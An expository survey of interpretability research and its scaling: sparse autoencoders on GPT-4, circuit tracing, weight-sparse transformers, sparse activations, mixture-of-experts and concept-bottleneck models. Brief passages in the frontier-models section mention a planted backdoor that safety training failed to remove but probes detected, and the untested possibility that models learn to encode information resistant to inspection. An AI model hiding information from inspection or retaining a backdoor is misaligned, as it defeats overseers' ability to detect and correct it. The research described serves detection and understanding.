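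In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) present and then test the argument that a larger network can dedicate more units to its features and so has less need of superposition. This assumes that the features stay the same, but a larger model may well use the extra units for things the smaller one left out.

Another version of the argument is about which features a model learns. Zimmermann and colleagues note that vision models trained on more pictures make mistakes more like people's. Perhaps such models rely on the same features people do, in which case people should find them easier to interpret.

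Barez and colleagues discuss the related Platonic representation hypothesis, which is that models trained separately on similar tasks develop similar internals, to a degree that depends partly on their size. Researchers have found the same kinds of attention patterns, features and circuits in different models and at different scales. The stronger claim that the representations themselves converge rests mainly on similarity scores, which recent studies have found to be fragile. Even if that claim is true, models could converge on a representation that no person can read. The practical benefit of convergence would be that an explanation worked out on one model might carry over to the next.

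### How a sparse autoencoder works

To measure any of this, researchers need to find features that the model has spread across many neurons. The main tool for language models has been the sparse autoencoder, a simpler network trained on the model's activations.

A researcher chooses one layer and records the model's activation there, a vector x, for billions of tokens of text. For each x, the encoder computes a strength for each of n candidate features, where n is far larger than the number of dimensions in x, and sets nearly all of them to zero. The decoder has one fixed direction for each feature. It adds up the directions of the few active features, weighted by their strengths, to give a reconstruction x̂:

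z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

TopK keeps only the k largest strengths. Training adjusts both matrices to minimize ‖x − x̂‖², the squared error of the reconstruction. Instead of TopK, earlier autoencoders used a penalty on the total strength of the features, which had the side effect of shrinking all of them.

The method assumes that an activation is a sum of a few directions drawn from a long list. If so, an autoencoder limited to a few directions at a time should come close to finding the right ones. To find out what a feature means, a researcher (or now usually another language model) reads the passages where the feature is most active and proposes a label.

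The last step checks how much the autoencoder has missed. The researcher runs the original model, replaces x with x̂ at the chosen layer, lets the remaining layers finish the computation and measures how much worse the predictions become. Users still get the model without this replacement, so a poor result shows a gap in understanding but doesn't make the model less capable.

### What happened on GPT-4

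In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on activations from GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, using 40 billion tokens. When they replaced the activations at a single layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute.

A more common way to score an autoencoder compares it with removing the layer's activation entirely. By that measure, the same autoencoder recovered 98.2% of the performance. Gao and colleagues distrust the measure because removing the activation does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. Their own measure is harsher because small gaps in loss correspond to large gaps in compute. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, training at Chinchilla's scale with a tenth of the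 compute raises loss by only about 0.08 nats, or 4%. OpenAI did not publish the equivalent constants for GPT-4, but the figure illustrates how a reconstruction can be nearly right and still reduce a model's performance to that of one trained with a tenth of the compute.

Larger autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately, and the error falls predictably with size. But the fitted formula predicts that some error would remain however many features were added. With 32 active features per token, the predicted remainder is about 20% of the error from always guessing the average activation. Gao and colleagues suggest that part of an activation may be unstructured noise, or may have a structure other than a sum of sparse features.

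The compute needed to train an autoencoder also rises quickly with its number of features, n. On GPT-4, the number of tokens an autoencoder needed before it stopped improving grew as n^0.65. The work per token is roughly proportional to n, so total training compute grows as about n^1.65, and doubling n roughly triples it.

Gao and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a series of smaller models that shared GPT-4's design. With the number of active features held at 32, larger models needed larger autoencoders to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the autoencoder grew. This is some of the clearest evidence that ordinary models get harder to interpret with scale. However, a larger model may use more features at each token, in which case the fixed limit of 32 would increase its error more.

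In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained an autoencoder with 34 million features, but according to Gao and colleagues, only 12 million of them ever became active. Features that never do are called dead. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of features die when they took no measures to prevent it. By changing how training starts and adding a term to the loss, they reduced the dead share to 7% in their largest autoencoder.

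An autoencoder can have low reconstruction error even if its features are hard to understand. An infinitely large autoencoder with one active feature per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each one its own feature, but this would explain nothing. Gao and colleagues reported that many of their features, especially in GPT-4, responded to more than one kind of thing.

They also tried a stricter test on GPT-2 small. They wrote a simple rule for each feature, based on short patterns of tokens, and replaced the feature's real strengths in the model with the ones the rule predicted. The model then did better than a version that explained only pairs of adjacent tokens. This is a modest result for such a small network, although the rules could capture only very simple patterns.

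### Later findings on sparse autoencoders

Researchers have since found several ways in which autoencoder features mislead. In feature absorption, a general feature fails to fire on some relevant inputs because a more specific feature fires instead. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with S, which may not fire on "short" because a separate feature for "short" does. Anyone using the general feature to detect words that start with S would miss that case. Enlarging an autoencoder also splits features. This is sometimes useful, as when a feature for "bank" divides into one for investment banks and one for river banks, but it can also produce features that only detect a particular word.

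More troubling, the features an autoencoder finds depend on its random starting point. Two autoencoders trained on the same data from different starting points often share fewer than half of their features, though frequent and clear ones tend to recur. Locatello and colleagues proved a related result for disentangled features, showing that the data alone could not identify the readable version. Sparsity is the kind of extra assumption that can avoid the limit in their theorem, but it identifies a unique set of features only if the true directions overlap very little. Barez and colleagues think that features in language models probably overlap too much for this.

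Results on practical tasks have also been disappointing. Barez and colleagues report that better scores on reconstruction and sparsity do not reliably make an autoencoder more useful for other tasks. When a researcher already knows which concept to look for, a probe trained on labelled examples is a more direct tool. Barez and colleagues also summarize a 2026 study in which Karvonen and colleagues gave AI agents tools for reading a model's activations and asked them to predict how the model would behave under changed conditions. These agents did no better than agents that saw only the transcripts.

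This weakens the hope that a large enough dictionary of features would amount to an understanding of the model. Autoencoders can still be useful for exploring a model when nobody knows what to look for, which was their original purpose.

### Circuit tracing

A feature shows what a model represents at one point, but not how the model computes one thing from another. Circuit tracing, which Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2025, tries to recover those steps. It applies to the MLPs, the blocks in each layer that transform the activation at one token position at a time. (Attention heads, the other main component, move information between positions.)

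Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but imitates the MLPs' computation instead of copying an activation. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. Researchers can replace all the MLPs with the transcoder to get a replacement model, then graph which features affected which others in producing a particular answer.

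For a single prompt, the replacement model can match the original exactly by copying its attention patterns and normalization factors and correcting the transcoder's errors at each layer. The graph shows how information flowed given those attention patterns, but not why the model attended where it did. When the researchers replaced the activations completely in a fairly small model with 18 layers, the replacement model's top prediction agreed with the original's on only about 50% of prompts. Barez and colleagues mention preliminary evidence that larger transcoders do better, but there has been little systematic study of how the method scales.

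### Direct comparisons of size

Zimmermann and colleagues used human judgments to test nine image models, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. They drew 84 units at random from each model, where a unit is a single output channel or neuron. Participants saw pictures that strongly activated a unit and pictures that barely did, then predicted which of two new pictures would activate it more. The study collected over 130,000 answers from more than 1,900 people.

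Participants were right about 80% of the time with real photographs as examples, compared with 50% for guessing, and the score hardly varied between models. Neither more parameters nor more training data helped, even though some models had trained on 400 million pictures and others on about a million. The newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. The 80% overstates how easy all nine models are to understand, because the new pictures were the most extreme cases available. Scores fell sharply when the researchers chose less extreme ones.

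In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated this kind of test for language models. They had GPT-4 simulate a neuron's activity from a written explanation and scored the explanation by how well the simulation matched the real activity. Gao and colleagues point out that an explanation scores well mostly by covering the cases where a neuron fires, and loses little for also covering cases where it doesn't. One feature fired only at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", yet an explanation that predicted activity on every "stop" scored well. The problem gets worse as features become more specific. If larger models have more specific features, this score would make them look easier to explain than they are.

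Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, applied methods developed on very small language models to the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. They studied how it answers multiple-choice questions, particularly how it gets from identifying the right answer to giving the letter beside it. Smaller models cannot do that last step. On MMLU, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 26% when it had to give the letter, hardly better than chance, while the 70-billion version scored 68%.

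The researchers measured how much each component directly raised the score of the correct letter. They then checked the result by activation patching, which means copying a component's activation from a run on one question into a run on another to see whether the answer changes. Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLPs. 45 of these components, 32 heads and 13 MLPs, accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect, and patching all 45 together recovered almost all of the model's performance.

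The researchers found the components more easily than they could explain them. Some of the heads seemed to attend to "the Nth item in a list", where N was the position of the right answer. This explanation worked when the answers were labelled A to D, but it only partly predicted what the heads did when the labels were replaced with random letters. The researchers also chose six subjects in which Chinchilla does well, and did not study how it knows the answers.

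| Study | What it examined | Model sizes | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmermann and colleagues | Single units, judged by people | 6.8 to 89 million parameters | No improvement with size |
| Gao and colleagues | Activations at one layer | A series of models up to GPT-4 | Larger models need larger autoencoders |
| Lieberum and colleagues | One narrow skill | 70 billion parameters | Components located, partly explained |
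| Liu and colleagues | Overlap between token directions | About 100 million to 70 billion parameters | Overlap shrinks with width |

These findings seem contradictory mainly because the studies measured different things. A single unit may be about as hard to interpret in a large model as in a small one, but the large model has more units, so interpreting all of them takes more work. It may remain feasible to locate the components behind one narrow skill at 70 billion parameters while becoming harder to account for everything the model represents. The directions that represent tokens could overlap less in wider models even as the number of other features grows.

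Zimmermann and colleagues' vision models were all smaller than the language models that Liu and colleagues examined, so the vision results can't settle what happens at billions of parameters. The Chinchilla study examined only one size of model, so it shows that the methods can run on a large model but not whether a large model is harder to explain than a small one.

Small networks are not necessarily well understood either. Barez and colleagues describe attempts to reverse-engineer small networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. A 2023 paper proposed an explanation, a 2024 paper argued that it was incomplete and offered another, and a 2025 paper found both incomplete.

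### Frontier models

Barez and colleagues conclude that current methods are hard to scale to frontier models, the most capable ones. Training a cross-layer transcoder on a model with nine billion parameters can take thousands of GPU hours, and they call doing the same for frontier models intractable. Probes take little enough compute to be practical, and some have worked well. In one case, safety training had failed to remove a deliberately planted harmful behaviour, but probes on the model's activations could detect almost perfectly whether it had been triggered. However, a probe gives only a coarse picture of what a model is doing.

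Changes in design add to the difficulty. Many recent models replace each MLP with a set of smaller ones, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Some have 256 or more experts per layer. If a researcher patches an activation in such a model, later layers may send the token to different experts, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the patch from the effect of the rerouting. Barez and colleagues also raise the possibility that capable models could learn to encode information in ways that resist inspection, though they don't claim that anyone has observed this.

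They expect the gap between what models can do and what people can analyse to widen as long as capabilities grow faster than the tools improve. They base this more on how much work current methods take and how much those methods can explain than on a measured decline in how intelligible models are. They also describe as largely untested the common assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer. They still expect post-hoc analysis to stay important in the medium term, because developers continue to deploy conventional models, which are not designed to be interpretable.

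## What does it cost to train a model with only a few nonzero weights?

A developer can train a model with far fewer connections rather than try to untangle an ordinary one after training. In an ordinary, or dense, network, each neuron connects to thousands of others. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes small language models trained at OpenAI in which nearly all the weights on those connections are exactly zero. These sparse models are much easier to interpret than dense models that predict equally well, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute.

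### Training with zeros

A weight is a parameter that sets the strength of one connection. The sparse models have roughly the design of GPT-2, and training them adds one operation to the usual process. After the optimizer adjusts the weights at each step, the program keeps the weights furthest from zero in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

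The optimizer calculates an adjustment for every weight, including those that have become zero, so a zero weight can become nonzero again if its adjustment is large enough. The model starts out dense, and the permitted number of nonzero weights usually falls steadily over the first half of training. The researchers found that reducing the number over a long period helped the optimizer, although schedules that cut it within the first few steps could reach a similar final loss.

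A neuron with only a few connections can read from and write to only a few places. Spreading one concept over many neurons would use up scarce connections, so limiting connections discourages superposition. Gao and colleagues also kept only a quarter of the activations at each point in the network. This helped a little, but stricter limits on activations made the results worse.

The training text was 35 billion tokens of Python code written by earlier OpenAI models. More than a quarter of it was deliberately simple and repetitive, which the researchers hoped would make interesting circuits appear in small models. This choice of text also makes the results weaker evidence about models that have to handle all kinds of text.

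### Measuring interpretability by circuit size

A circuit is the part of a network that carries out one behaviour. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a pruning algorithm searched for the smallest part of the model that could do it.

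The algorithm works on nodes. A node is a single neuron, a single channel in an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, the running list of numbers that all the layers share. An edge is a nonzero weight that connects two nodes. To remove a node, the algorithm freezes it at its average value over the training text. It learns which nodes to keep by minimizing

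(loss on the task) + k × (number of nodes kept)

where k is the price of a node. It then adjusts the selection until the loss on the task is 0.15 nats, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The interpretability score is the number of edges left, averaged over the tasks, so lower is better.

At about the same pretraining loss, circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model. Removing only the circuit for a task severely damaged performance on that task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

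A small circuit could still be incomprehensible, so the researchers checked by working out three circuits by hand. They chose ones that looked simple and spent about a day on each.

### Closing a string

A Python string must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The model's circuit for matching the marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

When the model reads the opening quotation mark, two neurons in the first MLP layer respond. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones, so it records the type of mark.

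An attention head then copies this record to the end of the string. The head compares a query from the current position with a key at each earlier position, and averages the values at those positions, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query. Here the quote detector supplies the key and the type record supplies the value, so the head gives the most weight to the opening mark and copies its type. The model predicts a double mark if the copied value is positive and a single mark if it is negative.

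The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. Because there are so few other edges to rule out, Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could find such a circuit just by following its edges, without knowing the task in advance.

### Counting brackets

A Python list inside another list needs two closing brackets at the end, while a flat list needs one. The model has to work out which kind of list it is in, and it does so in three steps:

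1. Each opening bracket activates a bracket detector.
2. An attention head gives equal weight to every position so far, so its output is the average of the detector over the whole text.
3. A second head turns that average into a yes or no. Above a certain threshold, it signals a nested list, and the model predicts two closing brackets.

The second step should really count the brackets, but it takes an average:

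depth signal ≈ (opening brackets) / (tokens so far)

Two opening brackets give a signal of 0.1 in 20 tokens but only 0.01 in 200. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one. It did, and the error grew in step with the fall in the signal. They also correctly predicted that stray opening brackets in a comment would make the model close a flat list twice.

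These predictions are the best evidence that the researchers had understood something real. They tested the long lists on the whole sparse model, not just the pruned circuit. The lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, so studying the sparse model had revealed a weakness in ordinary ones.

Even so, this circuit is harder to isolate than the one for strings. Its channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and parts that the explanation leaves out have another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace it without knowing the task. They only partly explained a third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string.

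### More sparsity and more size

Gao and colleagues varied the number of nonzero weights, the total number of weights (including zeros), and the amount of training text.

| Change | Capability | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total size | Worse | Smaller |
| Larger total size, same number of nonzero weights | Better | Smaller |
| More training text | Better | Generally larger |

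The first row is a trade-off between capability and interpretability. The second avoids it, because a larger model can be both more capable and easier to interpret. With the same number of nonzero weights, a larger model has more possible positions for them, so training can find more useful connections, and each neuron has fewer connections. Increasing total size therefore improves the whole capability-interpretability frontier, the best interpretability reachable at each level of capability.

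These results don't show that the extra compute needed for sparsity disappears with scale. The frontier relates capability to circuit size, not compute, and a larger model takes more compute even if most of its weights are zero. Dense models also improve as they get larger. Telling whether the penalty is a fixed offset would require measuring the extra compute at several scales, and Gao and colleagues give only a range of 100 to 1,000 times. The third row is also a problem for scaling these models in the usual way, since developers normally increase training text along with size.

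The result in the first row depends on how one measures interpretability. The researchers also tested whether they could replace each node in a circuit with a simple on-off switch, which would make the circuit easier to explain fully. By this measure, more nonzero weights generally improved interpretability, though the results were noisy.

The method has worked on models with at most tens of millions of nonzero weights. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Barez and colleagues still describe going beyond tens of millions as a challenge in their more recent survey.

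### Why zeros are expensive

Modern chips can't run a model 1,000 times faster just because 999 in 1,000 of its weights are zero. A GPU does most of its arithmetic in units called Tensor Cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. On Nvidia's H100, Tensor Cores perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip.

These blocks can measure up to 128 by 256, or 32,768 numbers. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero and the nonzero weights are scattered at random, a block of that size contains about 33 of them. Almost no block is all zeros, so the chip has to load and multiply nearly every block, including the zeros in it.

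The slower part of the chip can skip individual weights that are zero. Since it runs at about a sixteenth of the speed of the faster part, it should finish sooner once fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero. In practice, Gao and colleagues found that it did so only below 1%. Nvidia's chips also have a mode for matrices in which at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero, but this can at most double the speed.

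Training is harder to speed up than running a finished model. Of the six operations per parameter and token, two make the prediction, two pass the error back through the network and two work out how to adjust each weight. The first four use the weights, which are mostly zero, so a program could in principle skip most of them. The last two multiply activations by error signals, neither of which is sparse enough to help. Even if the first four took no time, training would be only three times as fast. The researchers suggest approximating the last step or doing it less often, but they haven't shown that this works. Training also takes more computation because the model starts dense and is made sparse slowly, though a faster schedule might avoid much of this.

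A chip designed for scattered weights would not solve the problem either. It would need wiring to carry any weight to any multiplier, which would take up space that a conventional chip uses for arithmetic. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models can never be as efficient as dense ones.

Under the pure power law with an exponent of 0.06, a hundredfold compute penalty raises loss by about 32% at equal compute, and a thousandfold penalty raises it by about 51%. These figures are rough because the exponent comes from other models. The gap is far larger than the gaps of a few percent considered earlier, and a developer who accepted it would also face a long delay.

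In a forum post also titled *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao's team say they are unlikely ever to use the method to pretrain frontier models directly. Their main aim is one fully interpretable model, perhaps as capable as GPT-3, which could teach researchers what kinds of circuits to look for in other models. The extra training cost would then be a one-time research expense rather than an added cost for every model.

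### Bridges to dense models

A sparse model could also serve as an explanation of a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model and connected the two with a bridge before every attention block and every MLP. Each bridge is a pair of simple maps that translate the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back.

Training rewards accurate translation. It also rewards hybrids, in which one model does the first part of the computation and the other finishes it, for making the same predictions as the original dense model. This pushes the sparse model to compute the same things at the same stage as the dense model, whereas a separately trained model might reach the same answers in another way.

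The researchers tested the bridges by changing one node in the sparse model, translating the change and applying it to the dense model. In one test, they gave a four-layer dense model a string that opened with a double quotation mark and altered the sparse node that records which type of quotation mark opened the string. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

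Users of a bridged system would still get the dense model, so they would lose no capability, but the developer would also have to pay for the sparse model. That would be very expensive for a frontier model, and Gao and colleagues suggest covering only a narrow range of important behaviour, such as deception or refusal. They describe the results as preliminary, and two tasks on a four-layer model can show little more than that the idea is worth pursuing. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) presents two ways around the inefficiency: extracting circuits from dense models and finding cheaper ways to train interpretable models.

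Dense models may also be less tangled than this work assumes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the MLP neurons of ordinary language models give as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do, and that researchers can trace circuits through them directly. If so, dense models may already offer part of the benefit of sparse training, although sparse features needn't be easy to understand.

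### Does the circuit match the model?

A pruned circuit can do a task without showing how the full model does it. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment on models trained on simple stories. On two of three language tasks, sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense model. On the third, predicting whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller than on the other tasks.

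Drori then gave the pruning algorithm a nonsense task. After a phrase such as "when Rita" and an action, the model should predict "when" if the name is female and "is" if it is male. No model would have learned this from ordinary text. The algorithm nevertheless found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with over 95% accuracy. The circuit for the real task, predicting "she" or "he", had about 10 nodes. Pruning can create behaviour that the full model doesn't have by removing the right nodes.

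Another test used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which the model should complete with "him", the pronoun for the first name. In the examples used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by looking at the first name, or by looking at the second and choosing the opposite gender. Drori ran the pruning 100 times. On sentences where both people had the same gender, the full model still gave the right pronoun a probability of 81% on average, so it must have been using the first name. Many of the pruned circuits gave it almost no probability, because they chose the opposite of the second person's gender.

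Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training. Drori's experiments also set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues froze them at their averages. Drori thinks freezing might give more faithful circuits, but that they would have around 100 nodes even for matching a pronoun to a name. The criticism is more serious for the claim that circuits are 16 times smaller, which relies on pruning alone, than for the bracket circuit, whose analysis correctly predicted failures of the whole model. Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits don't meet the strictest tests of faithfulness.

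### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a short rule can state when a single weight matters, considering all the text a model might see. They used neither pruning nor hand-picked tasks.

They deleted one weight and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model read those passages and proposed up to 100 rules for when the weight matters, each a small piece of code that looks at the nearby tokens. One weight, for example, matters when the current word is "import" or "from". To pass, a rule had to meet two conditions: restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%. They also rejected rules that applied to more than half of the text, since a rule that always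 applies wouldn't explain when the weight matters.

The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed, first on one sample of new text and then reliably across ten samples.

| Model | One sample | Ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, from Gao and colleagues | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, from Drori | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, from Drori | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they share a design and training text. Sparsity raised the reliable share from 1.5% to 9.6%. The stricter test widened the relative gap because most apparent successes in dense models depended on which text the researchers used.

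Most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still failed, some perhaps because the rules were too simple. A rule that looks at nearby tokens can't express "inside a quotation" or "refers to a person". The absolute percentages also varied by up to about 30 points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although the order of the four models stayed the same. A rule that predicts when a weight matters also doesn't explain what the weight contributes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim present their figures as evidence that single weights have identifiable roles, but don't claim to have explained the models.

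### Sparse activations

A designer can leave the weights dense and limit how many neurons are active at once. Anthropic tried a soft version of this in 2022. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the function that each MLP applies to its neurons with

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one, with most of the total going to the largest numbers. Multiplying each neuron's activation by its share lets strong neurons suppress weak ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A concept that uses one neuron, (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged, while one spread over four neurons, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its strength. This favors keeping each concept in a single neuron.

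The neurons seemed much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller, and the drop in performance was greater for larger models. This is some of the only direct evidence from language models that discouraging superposition hurts performance more as models grow, as the toy model of Liu and colleagues predicts. But the experiments were preliminary, and Elhage and colleagues did not fit a trend to the results.

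Adding a normalization step, which rescales the list of activations to a standard size, removed the penalty. In blinded tests, people could quickly find a plausible explanation for 60% of neurons in the resulting models, compared with 35% in ordinary models. The improvement was smaller in the largest models.

The normalization may have worked by allowing superposition again. SoLU shrinks a concept spread over many neurons but doesn't reduce it to zero, and the normalization can make it large again. Elhage and colleagues found evidence that some features were hidden this way, which would make those features even harder to find than before. They still considered the change worthwhile because people could understand more neurons overall. But if the hidden features explain the recovery in performance, SoLU did not really avoid the trade-off.

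A strict limit leaves no small activations to hide in. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, allowed only the K most active neurons in each MLP to have any effect and set the rest to zero. They trained 35 small models on children's stories, with different values of K and of M, the number of MLP neurons divided by the model's width of 256. The formula they fitted was

L = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

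Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%. Widening the MLP can offset this increase, but M has to grow by a factor of 8^(0.015/0.038), or about 2.3.

This comparison is between two sparse models, so it understates the extra computation needed relative to a dense model. The main sparse model, with M = 32 and K = 8, had about the same loss as a dense model with M = 4, so its MLP had to be eight times as wide. Inactive neurons save only some of the added computation, because the model must calculate how active every neuron is before it can choose the top eight. It can therefore skip only the second of the MLP's two matrix multiplications. Even if it skips that one entirely, the MLP does about four times as much arithmetic as the dense one. That is still far less than the extra computation required by sparse weights, but no one has tested whether this holds beyond models with five layers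 and a very simple vocabulary.

The sparse model was much more interpretable. A language model described each of 100 neurons, then used the description to guess which passages would activate the neuron. It was right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model, 60.5% for the dense model with the same loss and 66.7% for a dense model of the same width, where chance is 50%. Sparsity therefore accounted for most of the difference. Circuits were also small, with a median of 12 neurons for predicting one word in one sentence.

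Because the sparse model's features are known, Korznikov and colleagues could check whether a sparse autoencoder would find them. The autoencoder's features matched them poorly, averaging 0.47 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. The features of a transcoder, which imitates the MLP's computation, averaged 0.71. The network had exactly the structure that autoencoders assume, which is another reason to doubt what they find in ordinary models.

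### Sparsity that developers already want

Mixture-of-experts models use sparsity to save compute, by sending each token to only a few experts. They are not sparse in the sense that Gao and colleagues use, because nearly all of their weights are nonzero. But if this kind of sparsity also made models easier to understand, developers would gain some interpretability without spending extra compute.

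*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) found that, in toy networks, experts kept features more separate than dense networks did at about the same loss. The data were artificial, so the result may not carry over to language.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, tested 12 real language models on 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of computer code. They trained simple classifiers to detect each concept from only a few neurons. If a single neuron is enough, that neuron is largely dedicated to the concept. In mixture-of-experts models, classifiers using one neuron often came close to the best possible score, while in dense models they usually needed more neurons.

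The advantage was greater in models that use a smaller share of their experts for each token. Mixtral, which uses a quarter, did worse than a Qwen model that uses about 6%. Total size doesn't seem to explain the result, since OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters but uses only 1 billion at a time, clearly beat a dense 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. To improve efficiency, developers have been moving towards models with more experts that use a smaller share of them, so on this evidence their models should be getting easier to interpret.

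But the test favours mixture-of-experts models in two ways. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues reported the best layer of a dense model but the best expert in any layer of a mixture, which gives the mixture many more chances to do well by luck. They also tested each expert only on the tokens that the model sends to it. The router, which chooses the experts, has already partly sorted the text by then, so a neuron that seems to stand for one concept might look less specific on all text. Korznikov and colleagues disagree with Herbst's group and say that the units in these models still respond to several unrelated things.

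Herbst and colleagues also propose explaining whole experts instead of neurons. They had a language model label hundreds of experts and found that many perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting documents. This would leave far fewer parts to explain, but labeling an expert's task does little to explain how the expert performs it.

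## Can a language model route its predictions through named concepts and keep up?

Removing most of a model's connections makes it easier to trace, but training it then takes far more compute. An alternative that takes less compute is to leave the network dense and add one readable step at the end, which expresses the model's internal state as a mixture of named concepts before the model scores possible words. Guide Labs built Steerling-8B this way. Madsen and colleagues claim that the readable step carries a small penalty that doesn't grow with scale, and that the step becomes more interpretable in larger models.

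### Concept bottlenecks

Koh and others proposed concept bottleneck models for classification in 2020. Such a model first estimates a list of named concepts from the input, then predicts the answer from that list alone:

input → concepts → answer

A bird classifier, for example, might estimate wing colour and beak length, then name the species from those estimates alone. In the original design the second step is a weighted sum, so a person can see how much each concept contributed and correct any concept the model got wrong. Training requires labels for the concepts as well as the answers.

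A number trained to represent the concept "sports" may also encode information about gender, a problem known as concept leakage. Anyone who changes that number can still predict the effect on the output exactly, but they are changing more than the label "sports" describes.

The list of concepts is also never complete, and a strict bottleneck discards whatever the list leaves out. Espinosa Zarlenga and others loosened the bottleneck in 2022 to recover lost accuracy. In 2024, Guide Labs co-founder Aya Ismail and others built generative models with a second channel for unlabelled concepts. Steerling uses the same two channels.

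### Labelling the training text

No one had labelled enough text with concepts to pretrain a language model, so Madsen and colleagues built a system, Atlas, to label it. A language model tagged 44 million chunks of text, each about 150 tokens long (256 for mathematics and code), producing 14 million distinct tags. The researchers grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded incoherent clusters, had a language model name the rest and merged near-duplicates, which left 33,732 labels. They then trained a small model to assign these labels to any chunk and ran it over 1.5 trillion tokens.

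That last step, labelling the text, added only 2–3% to the compute used to train Steerling. The labelling model has about 0.6 billion parameters. At two operations per parameter per token, labelling took roughly 2 × 10²¹ operations, while training Steerling took 7.6 × 10²². The same labelled text can also train other models.

The researchers also checked whether people thought the names fit the concepts. They showed annotators the words most typical of a concept and asked them to rate different names for it, without saying where each name came from. On a scale of 1 to 5, the Atlas names averaged 3.98, names written by other people averaged 3.50, and the names of similar but different concepts averaged at most 2.72. The ratings covered only 34 concepts. In an earlier stage with 100 concepts, annotators found 17% of the word lists incoherent.

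Assigning the labels was less reliable than naming them. A language model rated the relevance of the concepts assigned to new chunks at 2.94 out of 5 on average.

Most of the library describes subject matter. Science accounts for 38% of the concepts, and only eight labels concern what Madsen and colleagues call alignment-relevant categories. The library would be much more useful for checking whether an answer drew on contract law than for finding signs of deception.

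### How a score splits into concepts

Steerling's transformer, the stack of attention and MLP layers that does most of the work in a language model, produces a list of 4,096 numbers at each position in the text. This list is the hidden state, h. An ordinary model multiplies h by a set of output weights to get a score for each possible token. Steerling first splits h into three parts:

h = known concepts + discovered concepts + residual

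Each known concept has its own direction, a list of 4,096 numbers that the model learns in training. The module estimates how active each concept is, from 0 to 1, multiplies the concept's direction by that estimate and adds up the results. The 101,196 discovered concepts work the same way, except that the training text has no labels for them. The residual is whatever the known and discovered concepts don't account for.

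In this invented example, h has only two numbers, (3, 2). The output weights for the token "judge" are (2, −1), so each part contributes twice its first number minus its second.

| Part | Activation × direction | Contribution to "judge" |
|---|---|---|
| Known concept: law | 0.9 × (2, 0) = (1.8, 0) | 3.6 |
| Known concept: sport | 0.1 × (0, 2) = (0, 0.2) | −0.2 |
| A discovered concept | 0.8 × (1, 1) = (0.8, 0.8) | 0.8 |
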